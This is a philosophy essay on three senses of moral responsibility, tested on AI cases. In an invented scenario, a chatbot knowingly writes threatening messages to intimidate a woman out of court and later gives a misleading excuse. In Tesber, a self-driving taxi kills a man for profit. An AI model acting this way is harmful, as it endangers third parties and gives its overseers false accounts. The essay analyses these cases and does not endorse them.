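# Three tests for blaming an AI system that helps do harm: attributability, answerability and accountability

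## Three senses of moral responsibility, and a case to test them on

Moral responsibility is the relation between an agent and its conduct that makes praise, blame and similar responses appropriate. Causal responsibility requires only having brought something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person may not be to blame for the explosion at all.

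For centuries philosophers discussed moral responsibility mainly as part of the problem of free will. Since the 1960s many have focused instead on blame: what people are responding to when they blame someone, and what a person must be like for blame to make sense. This work led to the view that "responsible" has three senses. An agent is responsible in the attributability sense when an act expresses the agent's own cares, values or character, so that others can judge the agent by it. An agent is responsible in the answerability sense when others can rightly ask for its reasons for acting. An agent is responsible in the accountability sense when others can fittingly resent it, make demands of it and hold it to account.

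Most adults can be responsible in all three senses, so there is seldom much reason to distinguish them. AI systems may be different. Some now produce fluent reasons and apologies, but it is far from obvious that anything they do expresses a character, or that they can understand anyone's anger.

### The threatening-messages case

In the threatening-messages case, an invented example, a woman has filed a court complaint against her former partner. He asks a chatbot for messages that will scare her into dropping the complaint. The chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that developers train to produce text. The model's stated reasoning, written before it answers, includes a line to the effect that the messages are meant to frighten her out of going to court. It then writes the messages. He sends them, and she withdraws the complaint.

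Afterwards someone asks the chatbot why it helped. It replies that it was trying to spare both sides a painful trial. When the person explains what the messages did to the woman, it says it is sorry and should have declined. In a variant of the case, everything is the same up to the request, but the chatbot refuses.

The man has plainly done wrong, and the company that offers the chatbot may have too, but this leaves open whether the chatbot is also responsible, and in which sense. The chatbot is causally responsible because the messages came from it, but that doesn't settle the question either, since the phone that delivered them also has a share of causal responsibility.

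### Strawson: resentment and the will behind an act

The modern discussion starts from a lecture that the British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave in 1962. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) addressed a stalemate over determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Those he called optimists held that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they steer behaviour in ways that society wants. His pessimists replied that efficacy is the wrong sort of basis, and that real guilt needs a kind of freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that the optimists' account left something out, but he thought the missing element was a range of ordinary feelings that neither side had looked at, not the freedom the pessimists wanted.

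These are the reactive attitudes, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which arise between people who deal with each other directly. In Strawson's example, someone who steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me may hurt me just as much as someone who does it in contempt, but only the contempt makes me really resent it. I resent the attitude toward me that the act expresses. Philosophers call this attitude, whether good will, ill will or indifference, the act's quality of will. Indifference is enough to cause resentment, which matters for the chatbot because hatred of the woman is an unlikely explanation of what it wrote.

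Strawson finds a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of regard behind resentment, indignation and guilt. A bystander who resents an injury on someone else's behalf feels indignation, and a wrongdoer who applies that demand to himself feels guilt or remorse. Strawson comes close to identifying the demand with the feelings: "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes."

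Resentment can lapse for two very different kinds of reason, which philosophers now call excuses and exemptions (Strawson himself speaks only of two groups of pleas). An excuse, such as "he didn't mean to", "he hadn't realized", "he was pushed" or "they left him no alternative", concerns the particular injury. Anyone who accepts it concludes that the act, despite appearances, showed no lack of regard. The excuse doesn't change the agent's standing, so people will still resent him if he treads on someone's hand in contempt tomorrow.

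An exemption concerns the agent. Strawson's examples include "he's only a child" and, in the language of the time, "he's a hopeless schizophrenic". People who accept such a plea stop directing the usual demand at the agent, or direct it only in part. Strawson also briefly mentions pleas that fall somewhere in between, such as "he wasn't himself" or a claim that the agent acted under post-hypnotic suggestion.

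The chatbot could have an excuse or an exemption. If the man had told it that the messages were lines for a play, it would have an excuse, because it would not have known what it was helping with. Someone who says that it is only a program, and that nobody can sensibly demand goodwill from a program, is offering an exemption. In the case as described, the excuse of ignorance looks weak if the model's stated reasoning is any guide to what it had registered. The exemption does not depend on what the model had registered.

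Someone who exempts an agent takes what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing the agent as something to manage, treat, cure or train, or perhaps just to avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. "Though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him," Strawson writes, and you cannot reason with him either, though you can pretend to. People sometimes look at normal adults this way, as a relief from the strain of involvement, but he thinks they cannot keep it up for long.

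Strawson admits that his dichotomies are crude. He notes that parents treat a small child partly as a creature to train and partly as someone who can already give and receive adult attitudes, and that the mixture shifts as the child grows. He is less careful about people who cannot feel guilt or remorse and so, "as we say", have no moral sense. On his account, such people are not targets of resentment, and we take the objective attitude towards them, seeing them as people to be managed. But most people who meet a man like that also think he is cruel, and think less of him for it.

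### Watson's two faces

Gary Watson's essay "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) allowed for this reaction. Watson separated accountability, which is roughly what Strawson had described, from attributability. He linked attributability to aretaic appraisal, named after the Greek word for excellence or virtue. This means judging how well or badly an act reflects on what a person cares about and stands for, as when we call someone brave, selfish or cowardly.

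One of Watson's examples is a colleague who fails to return a book. According to Carlsson, in *Shame and Attributability*, Watson held that calling this conduct "shoddy" already blames the colleague, without claiming that the colleague deserves bad treatment or even anyone's anger. The judgement need not be about morality in a narrow sense. A person who gives up a risky vocation for a dull, secure job, against her own ideals, may have been cowardly without wronging anybody.

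Accountability is harsher. On Watson's view, as Levy summarises it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, a person is accountable for an act if others can fairly impose sanctions on her because of it. It seems unfair to sanction someone for what she could not help, so philosophers usually attach a stricter requirement of control to accountability. A man who never notices that his friends are in distress may have little control over his inattention, so it is doubtful that anyone can hold him to account for it, even though it shows how little he cares. Fischer and Tognazzini, in *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011), distinguish the two senses differently. They say that attributability concerns the link between an agent and her action, while accountability concerns her possible dealings with the moral community.

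Accountability gets most of the attention because it comes with anger and penalties. In an essay quoted by the blog The Fourth Heaven (2008), however, Watson called it "only part, and not necessarily the most important part" of the idea of responsibility.

### Shoemaker's three senses

David Shoemaker added answerability as a separate sense of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). He was replying to the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon and others, who held that being responsible for something is, roughly, being open to a demand to justify it. Shoemaker objected that this view conflates attributability with answerability and neglects accountability.

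Shoemaker argued largely from cases. In one, a mother judges her serial killer son to be worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Shoemaker thinks she could not justify her love if asked, because it never rested on reasons. It still shows a great deal about who she is, so an attitude can be attributable to a person who cannot answer for it.

Shoemaker used the example of a married couple to separate answerability from accountability. Every year George misses Martha's hints and gives her carnations, her least favorite flowers, for their anniversary. She is privately disappointed and stops hinting. In another version she finds proof that George has had several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George has to answer for the carnations as a failure, but Martha holds him to account for the affairs because they flout a demand that defines the marriage. Smith (2012),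 in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, thinks that answerability covers both stories and is the only kind of moral responsibility.

Shoemaker (2015) developed the theory further in *Responsibility from the Margins*, starting from people toward whom others have mixed feelings, including those with psychopathy, autism, dementia, depression or an intellectual disability. Others' responses to them fit neither of Strawson's two options, full participation and the objective attitude. Shoemaker's explanation was that "quality of will" stands for several things. In *Qualities of Will* (2014), he had observed that philosophers read Strawson's "will" variously as character, judgement and regard for others, and that no single reading could account for every response. He proposed keeping all three readings and matching each to its own sense of responsibility. Shoemaker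 (2020), in *Responsibility*, acknowledges that this goes beyond anything explicit in Strawson, whose view only leaves the possibility open.

Attributability, the first of the three senses, concerns character. It requires what the review in Metapsychology, *Responsibility from the Margins*, calls a "deep self", meaning clusters of cares and commitments that show in what the agent does. Very young children and animals may have no character in this sense. An adult may have one but, under a compulsion, do something that does not express it. Attributability does not require any grasp of moral reasons.

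To be answerable for an act, an agent must, at least to a degree, have been able to see the considerations against it as reasons. Talbert (2016) explains why in a review of *Responsibility from the Margins*. One must be able to ask the agent, "Why did you do this instead of not doing it?", and that question has no real answer if the agent could see only reasons in favour. Regret has the same structure, since a person who regrets a choice thinks about the alternative they did not choose.

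Accountability requires regard for others, which Shoemaker understands as the ability to see other people's interests as reasons, or to feel what they feel. It also requires the ability to respond to blame. He describes anger as a way of communicating a demand that the person who did the slighting take up the slighted person's point of view and acknowledge what happened. Communicating this demand makes sense only if the other party can understand it and comply. Shoemaker's emphasis has shifted since 2011, when he tied accountability closely to sanctions.

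| Sense | What others judge | What the agent must be capable of | Responses it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Having lasting cares and commitments and expressing them in action | Disdain or contempt; admiration |
| Answerability | Judgement | Weighing reasons for an act against reasons for not doing it | Disapproval, and regret in the agent; approval and pride |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Seeing others' interests as reasons or feeling with them, and understanding what anger demands | Anger, resentment and indignation, and guilt in the agent; gratitude |

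### How someone can pass one test and fail another

Shoemaker's main test case is the psychopath. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* lists the typical traits, including superficial charm, habitual lying, manipulativeness and a profound lack of empathy, remorse or guilt. It says psychopaths make up under one per cent of the population but commit a very large share of violent crime.

Suppose a psychopath torments a colleague for amusement. The act expresses what he is like, so he is responsible in the sense of attributability, and disdain is a fitting response to his cruelty. On Shoemaker's account he is not answerable for it, or only in a thin sense. He knows that the colleague is suffering, but he has a serious deficit in seeing the suffering as a reason to stop, so he did not act cruelly because he weighed that reason badly. He is not accountable either, because to be angry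 at him is to demand that he appreciate the harm he has caused, and he lacks the empathy to do so.

Talbert notes that parts of this verdict sound odd, since most people who call a man cruel also disapprove of him, partly because of the judgements he is disposed to make. Shoemaker can reply that his claim concerns a particular response that only a competent judge of reasons can merit, whatever people call their emotions. Talbert has a deeper doubt about anger. People stay angry at the dead, and at the devoted Mafioso, with little or no hope of getting through to them. If that anger is appropriate, perhaps some anger at a psychopath is too.

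Shoemaker suggests that some people at the high-functioning end of the autism spectrum are answerable, because they can compare reasons, but not accountable, because their empathy is impaired. He suggests the reverse for some adults with mild intellectual disabilities. It may be inappropriate to criticise such a person's poor moral judgement but fitting to demand that she feel what she has done, because she can do that without elaborate judgement. Someone who slights a friend on a whim can be accountable for an act that reveals nothing about his character.

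These verdicts depend on claims about the psychology of whole groups of people, and a critic could dispute any of them on that ground. But if even some are right, a person can meet the conditions for accountability without meeting those for answerability, and vice versa. Likewise, good evidence that an AI model can compare reasons would not settle whether it has any regard for people, and evidence that it has stable dispositions resembling a character would not show that it can understand a reproach.

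### Fitting blame and useful blame

All of these verdicts are about which responses fit. A response fits when its object has the feature the response presents it as having. Fear presents a thing as dangerous, so it is fitting to fear a rabid dog but not a moth, regardless of whether the fear helps or harms anyone. Resentment presents someone as having shown ill will or indifference, and philosophers disagree about what else must be true of an agent before resentment fits.

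Some philosophers have thought the only question worth asking about blame is whether it is useful. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that asking who is responsible is just asking where to apply a motive so that punishment and reward have their intended effect. For J. J. C. Smart, in 1961, blaming someone meant judging the conduct bad and adding that the person would have refrained if given a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports R. Jay Wallace's objections that this approach leaves out the backward-looking attitude in blame, which is directed at the individual who did wrong, whereas a concern with good results extends to anyone a show of blame might influence. In exceptional cases, the approach could even justify treating people as blameworthy when everyone in charge knows they are innocent.

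Resentment can also be fitting without being useful, as it may be when its target is long dead. As Shoemaker reads Strawson, my resentment is appropriate because of what you did and the attitude you did it with, regardless of any benefit it may bring. Strawson accepted that practices of blame regulate behaviour, and that people can have good reason to change them when they fail to. But he objected that the optimists had mistaken an expression of moral feeling for a tool: "Our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them."

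Even so, he would have disliked the word "fitting". Some pessimists tried to use an "intuition of fittingness" to get from metaphysical freedom to deserved punishment, and he called it "a pitiful intellectualist trinket". Later writers use the word more modestly, for the match between an emotion and its object.

Carlsson reports that Shoemaker separates the question of whether anger is fitting from whether it is fair to express it, since an outburst can hurt and a private feeling usually does not. Carlsson points out that even open blame may do no harm, and imagines a gang of bullies who compete at humiliating their victim, one of whom takes the victim's resentment as a sign of success. But guilt necessarily hurts the person who feels it, so Carlsson ties accountability to deserving to feel guilty, which is a stronger condition than fittingness.

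Suppose the company retrains its chatbot after the threatening-messages case and the chatbot stops writing such messages. The retraining is useful, but in Strawson's terms it belongs with treatment and control, which are part of the objective attitude. The engineers can do it without taking a view on whether the chatbot was to blame, and its success would not show that anyone's resentment of the chatbot had been fitting.

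### The chatbot under each test

The attributability test applies to the model's writing the messages after it had noted what they were for. Did writing them express something the model cares about or stands for, so that calling it callous or servile describes the model itself? If so, would the refusal in the variant express something better?

Answerability depends on whether the chatbot could weigh the reason it later gave, sparing both sides a trial, against the woman's fear and her right to go to court. It also depends on whether the chatbot acted on that reason or only produced a plausible one when asked.

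The woman may be angry at the chatbot as well as at the man who used it. Did the chatbot show her ill will or indifference, and is it the kind of thing she can demand regard from? When it says it is sorry, has it understood what she is demanding of it?

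## The view that the three senses cannot be separated

The chatbot can pass one test and fail another only if the tests are separate. Angela Smith thinks they are not, because answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, attributability without answerability is not responsibility, and accountability is just answerability for breaking an obligation to someone.

### Smith's single account

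On Smith's "rational relations view", people are responsible for an act or attitude if it reflects their evaluative judgements, meaning their sense of what matters and what counts as a reason for what. Calling them responsible means that others could sensibly ask them to justify it. Nobody can sensibly ask a man to justify his height, though they could ask what caused it.

The demand only has to make sense, even if nobody is in a position to make it and the person has forgotten her reasons or never thought about them. So answerability covers much more than deliberate choice. A man doesn't choose to forget his wedding anniversary, but his wife can still ask how he could, because what people remember usually depends on what they think is important. A person can be answerable for an act without being blameworthy, since the act may not have broken any moral norm.

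Smith thinks that judging someone already involves asking for a justification. In earlier work she compared calling a person ugly with calling her selfish. Being called ugly may hurt, but it leaves the person with nothing to defend, while being called selfish challenges her to defend the weight she gave to other people or admit that it was too little. Smith doubts that a judgement of character can be serious and yet demand nothing, as Watson and Shoemaker believe.

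Smith's evidence comes from how people talk. Someone calls Joe a coward and a disloyal friend for not visiting Bill in hospital after an accident, then takes it back on learning that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Smith concludes that people use such words only for agents they regard as answerable. She also thinks Shoemaker's standard for attributability is too broad, because it covers any feature that explains someone's motives and attitudes in moral matters. That would include Tourette syndrome and severe depression, which hardly anyone holds people responsible for.

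I don't think Joe's case settles much, because Shoemaker can explain it too. On his view, Joe's absence isn't attributable to him because a compulsion doesn't express what Joe cares about. Smith has a related problem, because the fears of someone with Joe's disorder seem to reflect judgements, though mistaken ones, and she admits that she has only the outline of an argument for excluding them.

Shoemaker takes Martha's private disappointment over the carnations to show that George is answerable but not accountable. Smith supposes instead that Martha bursts out, with real resentment, that she doesn't like carnations. George has done nothing different, so she argues that it would be odd if he had become responsible in a new sense. His affairs merit a stronger reaction because they are worse. For Smith, disappointment, resentment and open reproach lie on one continuum, and an answerable agent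 is eligible for all of them. The seriousness of the failing, the critic's relationship to the agent and the critic's own standing still affect which response is right, but these belong to what Scanlon calls the ethics of blame. Smith's *Deep Responsibility* extends the same idea beyond morality, to aesthetic and epistemic criticism.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers the kind of responsibility from the kind of reaction. It is weaker against Shoemaker's later theory, on which accountability depends on the agent's capacities. George can feel for Martha and understand her anger in every version of the story, so the story is no evidence about agents who lack those capacities. Smith also concedes that if being responsible meant being a proper target of eternal damnation, the conditions would be far stricter, and this might even be a distinct conception of responsibility. Carlsson, who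 ties accountability to deserving to feel guilty, could ask why lesser deserved suffering doesn't also require stricter conditions.

### Scanlon and Talbert

Smith drew on Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which tied responsibility to attitudes that are sensitive to a person's judgements about reasons. By *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon had shifted his emphasis to relationships. He imagines learning that a close friend laughed along at a party while others made cruel jokes about him, and then revealed things Scanlon had told the friend in confidence. On this account, blaming the friend means judging that the friend's conduct has impaired the friendship and revising one's attitudes accordingly, perhaps by no longer confiding in the friend. Smith doesn't follow Scanlon here, and notes that Scanlon no longer ties moral criticism to even an implicit demand for justification. According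 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others complain that Scanlon's later account doesn't make resentment central to blame.

In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Matthew Talbert (2021) defends the view that attributability is enough for accountability, so if an agent really is cruel, others may resent him for it. The apparent conflict with Smith's claim that attributability alone is no responsibility at all is mostly a difference in wording. Both philosophers look for an act that reflects the agent's judgements about reasons, and both think such an act can make resentment appropriate even if the agent has no further capacities.

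According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view leads its defenders to reject familiar excuses based on a terrible upbringing, lack of control, or the fact that nobody could expect the agent to see that the act was wrong. Levy thinks this is a mistake, because blame has fairly strict conditions about what the agent knew, and only a theory that makes responsibility depend on choice can account for them.

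### Commitments that survive the agent's own judgement

Shoemaker's best evidence that attributability can occur without answerability comes from people whose feelings conflict with their own judgments. Besides the serial killer's mother, he describes a woman who still cares about a former partner who treated her horribly. He says it would be pointless to ask either woman for a justification, because they have no reasons to offer.

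Smith isn't convinced that the care lacks reasons. A mother who gave the boy up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel it. So the care seems to respond to a shared history, which a person can see as a reason even while judging that other reasons outweigh it. Smith admits that she can't prove this and that examples won't settle it. Some psychologists, notably Jonathan Haidt, hold that people often make up justifications for their moral attitudes afterwards. Smith replies that a quick intuition may contain a judgement even if the person later invents the explanation for it.

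*Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs, 2013) offers a reply that works even if the mother has no reasons. It draws on the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's study of the question "Why?" as people ask it about intentional actions. Sometimes the question doesn't apply. A man pumping water into a house can reject "Why are you pumping poison?" if he didn't know the water was poisoned. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" has no justification, but he accepts that the question was a proper one to ask him.

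A person who asks "Why?" might want two things. One is information about the agent's reasons, and Shoemaker is right that the mother has none to give. The other is for the agent to defend or disavow what she did or felt. Someone can disavow a plan by dropping it, or an action under way by stopping. The thief can't undo his theft, but he can admit that it was wrong. Hubbs thinks the mother does something similar when she says she shouldn't care about her son and keeps caring, so she is answerable even though she has no reasons to give. If Shoemaker objects that she can't control her love, Hubbs replies that this assumes responsibility requires control, which Scanlon and Smith deny.

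I think Hubbs shows that the mother's love is open to criticism in a way that a sneeze isn't. He doesn't show that the love contains a judgement, as Smith's theory requires. Hubbs's test may also be too easy to pass. He counts phobias among the attitudes a person can be called on to disavow, whereas Smith says that nobody is morally responsible for a genuine phobia. Being able to say "I know this is unjustified" can't be enough for answerability, or people would be answerable for much that Smith wants to exclude.

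### Agents who weigh reasons but have no regard for others

The psychopath, who weighs reasons but doesn't count other people's suffering among them, poses the opposite problem. Watson calls him cruel but does not hold him accountable. Dana Nelkin, another philosopher of responsibility, thinks he isn't cruel, because he lacks respect for people but doesn't disrespect them, which would require some understanding of what he was rejecting. Talbert thinks he is cruel and that it is appropriate to resent him.

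Part of the argument concerns Psychlops, a creature Watson invented. It can judge that something tastes good and that this counts in favour of eating it, but it can judge almost nothing else. If it eats you, it has in a sense "judged" that your death doesn't matter, but it seems too simple to be malicious. Nelkin suspects that the psychopath shows no more ill will than Psychlops does. Talbert replies that psychopaths weigh reasons in all areas of human life, live among other people as colleagues and relatives, and can oppose someone's interests precisely because they are that person's interests.

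He then asks the reader to imagine two people who injure you to get something they want. Each foresees the injury, and neither stops to wonder whether it is justified. One of them could have seen that it was wrong, while the other, a psychopath, could not. Their motives and their awareness of the harm are the same, so he asks why you should resent only one of them. Nelkin answers that real indifference means grasping a moral fact and not caring about it. That doesn't help, because the first person could have grasped the fact but didn't. If resentment requires actual understanding, many ordinary thoughtless wrongdoers don't deserve it either.

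One way to resist this is to accept Jada Strabbing's proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that resentment includes the thought that the other person could have acted with better will. If she is right, whether resentment fits an agent depends on whether the agent had the capacity to do so, even if it never used it. Talbert's fallback is that even if resentment includes this thought, a closely related blaming emotion does not, and that emotion fits the psychopath.

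That fallback seems to me to concede more than Talbert admits. If there are two blaming emotions, and some agents merit only one of them, then there are two sets of conditions again, which is roughly what Shoemaker wanted. Talbert can reply that the two emotions are so alike that the difference is unimportant. In *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, Talbert (2018) also attacks the separation more directly, arguing that Shoemaker has weaker reasons than he supposes for requiring special competences for each kind of responsibility.

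### Does responsibility need other people?

Smith ties responsibility to other people's demands and Strawson ties it to their reactive attitudes, so both seem to assume that responsibility requires a moral community, a group of people who owe things to one another. Michael Zimmerman argued in 2016 that no interpretation of this idea is both true and significant.

Zimmerman's most vivid case is a murderer who kills everyone else on earth. Nobody is left to blame her, but it would be grotesque to conclude that she has escaped responsibility. Someone who had always lived alone on an island and beat his dog without mercy would also be blameworthy. One can reply that if someone were there, that person could fittingly blame him, but then the community is only hypothetical. Zimmerman thinks the culprit deserves a response because of facts about the culprit.

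He also thinks that I owe you an answer for what I did at least partly because I'm already the sort of agent who can be blameworthy for it, rather than the other way round. And a demand for justification suits blame much better than praise, since we rarely ask people to justify doing the right thing. Smith has acknowledged that praise is harder for her account to explain, and suggests that to praise someone is to recognise that they did more than morality requires.

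Benjamin De Mesel defended the interpersonal view in *Is Moral Responsibility Essentially Interpersonal?*, objecting among other things that Zimmerman had mischaracterised Strawson. Zimmerman answered in *Strawson or Straw Man?* (2017), and De Mesel replied in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community* (2018). Smith can answer part of Zimmerman's attack, because she requires only that a demand make sense, whether or not there is anyone to make it. But if Zimmerman is right that the demand is a consequence of responsibility, it can't be what holds the three senses together. It would also follow that a chatbot can't be cleared of responsibility just because it belongs to no moral community.

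### All or nothing for an AI system

Smith and Talbert are arguing about people, but if they are right that there is only one sense of responsibility, then an AI system that is responsible for harmful compliance is open to every blaming response, including resentment. A system that isn't responsible is open to none of them, so even calling it callous is a mistake. The view concerns which responses are open, not how strong they should be, so a responsible system that did something minor might deserve only mild disapproval.

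Smith can't accept that an AI system really showed ill will but that resenting it would be unfitting, in the sense of misrepresenting the system. If ill will is a judgement about how little someone matters, an agent that makes such judgements is answerable for them, and fitting resentment requires only answerability. She can accept that the system showed ill will and that nobody may resent it, provided the objection comes from the ethics of blame. Resentment might be useless, bad for the person who feels it, or hypocritical in someone who has used the same chatbot to frighten others.

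In the threatening-messages case, Smith would ask whether writing the messages reflected the model's own judgement that the woman's fear was not reason enough to refuse. The model's stated reasoning mentioned that the messages were meant to frighten her, but that doesn't show that the model weighed her fear. If it did, and gave her fear too little weight, then "callous" is a true description, the talk of sparing both sides a painful trial is an attempted justification that she can reject, and she is not mistaken to resent the chatbot. If it made no such judgement, anyone who called the chatbot callous should take it back, as Joe's critic did, and blame only the man and perhaps the company.

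Talbert would reach the same two possibilities by asking whether the model is more like the psychopath or like Psychlops. A chatbot that can discuss fear, trials and legal rights handles far more considerations than Psychlops. But the psychopath also guides his conduct by his judgements, and fluent discussion doesn't prove that a chatbot does. Hubbs's account doesn't make the question easier to answer. When the chatbot says it should have declined, its words have the form of a disavowal, but the mother's disavowal counts because she recognises that the question "Why?" applies to her.

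I wouldn't put much weight on the chatbot case as a counterexample to Smith. Someone may feel certain that the chatbot was callous and equally certain that resenting it is a mistake, but what we should say about such an unfamiliar agent is what is in dispute. A defender of separate tests needs an argument that doesn't rely on AI cases.

Macnamara (2009), in *Holding others responsible*, distinguishes two ways of holding someone responsible for conduct, deep moral appraisal and accountability. This gives a defender of separate senses a start, but Smith already accepts that responses differ. The defender also has to show that the responses have different conditions, so that resentment requires some capacity, such as feeling for others or understanding a reproach, that serious criticism of character doesn't. The criticism also has to be more than grading, because otherwise calling a chatbot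 callous would be like calling a car unsafe.

To answer Talbert, the defender must also explain why a capacity that an ordinary wrongdoer never used should change what his act expressed. Strabbing's proposal may do this. For the chatbot, the defender must also say which capacity it lacks, and why an agent without that capacity still has enough of a character to be called callous.

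## The view that an AI system can show a bad quality of will

If we distinguish the senses of responsibility, we can consistently say that a machine acted callously and that resenting it would be a mistake. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) defend the first claim. They write about "realistic" AI systems, meaning ones that exist or very probably will soon, such as self-driving cars, healthcare robots and autonomous weapons. They argue that some of these can literally be blameworthy in the attributability sense, because the systems' actions can express a lack of good will.

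This view concerns attributability blame, which combines a negative judgement of the agent with disapproval of its conduct and does not involve anger. In an example adapted from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, a strike is coming in France. One person blames the lorry drivers for being greedy, and another blames the management for being stingy. Both can do this calmly, though they are plainly blaming someone.

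Altehenger and colleagues think this kind of blame can be useful even when its target is a machine, because it can express protest or start a conversation about right and wrong. But they also ask whether it is fitting. They compare blaming something that isn't blameworthy to being amused by a joke that isn't funny.

They also have to assume, against Smith and Talbert, that attributability is only one kind of responsibility. Otherwise, the machines they consider blameworthy would also be appropriate targets of resentment.

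### Travis and Tesber

Travis drives an SUV taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that speed earns money and that obeying traffic rules usually pays, except when nobody is watching. One night, in a long narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the street. Travis can't drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. It is dark, his passengers are deep in conversation, and nobody will find out, so he runs the man over.

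Tesber is a self-driving SUV taxi whose main goal on the road is to maximise profit. It has learned the same things about speed and traffic rules. It monitors its passengers and its surroundings, so it registers that nobody is watching. It detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to reach its goal, and does so.

Travis is ruthless and selfish, and few people would hesitate to say so. Someone who wants to avoid blaming Tesber can either deny that Travis's indifference to morality makes him blameworthy or look for a difference between the two cases. Altehenger and colleagues assume that the first option is wrong. The most obvious possible difference is that Travis really doesn't care, while a car "doesn't care" only figuratively. In their main argument, they respond by restating "not caring" in terms that they think are literally true of some machines, and then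 try to show that Tesber's not caring, in those terms, explains the killing.

### Caring as desiring

The translation follows a proposal from Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014). To care about something is to desire it intrinsically, that is, for its own sake, and to be indifferent to it is to lack that desire.

Altehenger and colleagues take their definition of blameworthiness from the same book and simplify it slightly. An agent is blameworthy for a piece of behaviour if one of two facts explains that behaviour by rationalising it:

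- (a) the agent has an intrinsic desire for what is wrong or bad, in whole or in part, and conceives of it correctly; or
- (b) the agent lacks an intrinsic desire for what is right or good, in whole or in part, correctly conceived.

In Arpaly and Schroeder's version, an agent is blameworthy to the extent that the act manifests such a desire or such an absence.

A desire for the whole of the right is a desire for whatever the true moral theory recommends. If act utilitarianism were true, it would be a desire to maximise happiness. A desire for part of the right is a desire to do something there is some moral reason to do, such as relieving suffering, telling the truth or not killing people. "Rationalising" means, roughly, that the behaviour makes sense as an attempt to satisfy the agent's desires as far as possible.

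Huck Finn is the clearest illustration of the phrase about correct conception. He protects Jim from slave-catchers while believing that Jim is someone's property. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder think Huck deserves praise if he is moved by a desire that everybody be treated with respect. If he only wants never to turn in a friend, he doesn't deserve praise, because that desire would also protect a friend who was planning something dreadful.

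Other philosophers explain quality of will differently. Shoemaker ties caring to emotional dispositions, while Scanlon, Smith and Talbert focus on judgements about reasons. Altehenger and colleagues don't want to claim that machines have emotions or make normative judgements, and desires seem easier for a machine to have. They add that if machines turn out to have the other capacities too, some machines would also be blameworthy on the rival accounts.

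### Whether a machine can want anything

Philosophers disagree about what desires are, so Altehenger and colleagues consider whether Tesber could have an intrinsic desire for profit under each of four theories. They attribute a mind to Tesber only in a minimal sense, without consciousness, self-awareness or speech.

On the simple form of the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The desire is intrinsic if the disposition doesn't depend on a more basic one. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make money, and it has no further aim in doing so. One might object that Tesber's representations aren't beliefs, because beliefs must play a part in producing speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that by this standard infants, most animals and some adults with severe aphasia would have no desires,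 and that any standard loose enough to include them would also include Tesber or a similar system. The objection would be even weaker against a chatbot, which does little except produce language.

Teleofunctionalists say that a desire is a state whose proper function is to cause certain behaviour, much as a heart's function is to pump blood. In animals, such functions come from evolution or learning. Tesber never evolved, but most teleofunctionalists allow that a designer's intentions can also give a state its function. Otherwise, even an android with the same dispositions and information processing as a human being would have no desires, which Altehenger and colleagues find unacceptable.

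Arpaly and Schroeder hold the third view, the reward theory. On this theory, desiring something intrinsically means having a reward system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. If her smile is at least a little unexpected, his brain is more likely to release a learning signal that strengthens the link between seeing her step and making his own, so he is more likely to respond the same way next time. Louis therefore intrinsically desires that people smile at him. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, has much the same structure. A game-playing program that learns from a player's positive feedback would then desire positive feedback, and Tesber would desire profit if representing a profit triggers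 its learning.

This theory may not extend to machines. Arpaly and Schroeder describe intrinsic desires as a natural kind, "states of the brain", and a natural kind need not include everything that works in a similar way. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also doubts that all desire is based in the reward system even in people, since some desires may come from judgements about what would be best. Developers often stop training a system before they release it, so the learning signal that shaped the system no longer operates in it. It is unclear on this theory whether such a system still has a reward-based desire or only habits left behind by one.

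The review's other worry, about addiction, may matter more for machines than it first appears. Addictive drugs stimulate the learning signal artificially, so the desire for them can grow without limit. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, an addict whose desire for drugs swamps every decent desire should be a clear case of bad will. Yet people judge someone who leaves an infant in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine a little less harshly than someone who does it to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that habit drives much of what addicts do and that their cravings exaggerate their desires. The reviewer isn't persuaded. If a corrupted learning signal partly excuses an addict, it might also partly excuse a machine whose developers mistakenly rewarded the wrong thing.

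The phenomenological theory is the hardest for Tesber to satisfy. It identifies desires with dispositions to have feelings, such as pleasure when one comes to believe that something has happened. Altehenger and colleagues argue that feelings depend on physical or functional properties, and that because nobody knows which ones, nobody can rule out that a realistic AI system has them. They are right, but this supports a much weaker conclusion than the other three theories do, because not knowing whether Tesber feels anything is no reason to think that it does.

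They conclude that there are strong reasons to accept the idea of machine desires, or at least to take it seriously. Three of the four theories support this conclusion, but that count makes their case look a little stronger than it is. Those three all define desire by what a state does or is for, so someone who thinks that wanting requires feeling will reject all of them.

### How an absence can explain an act

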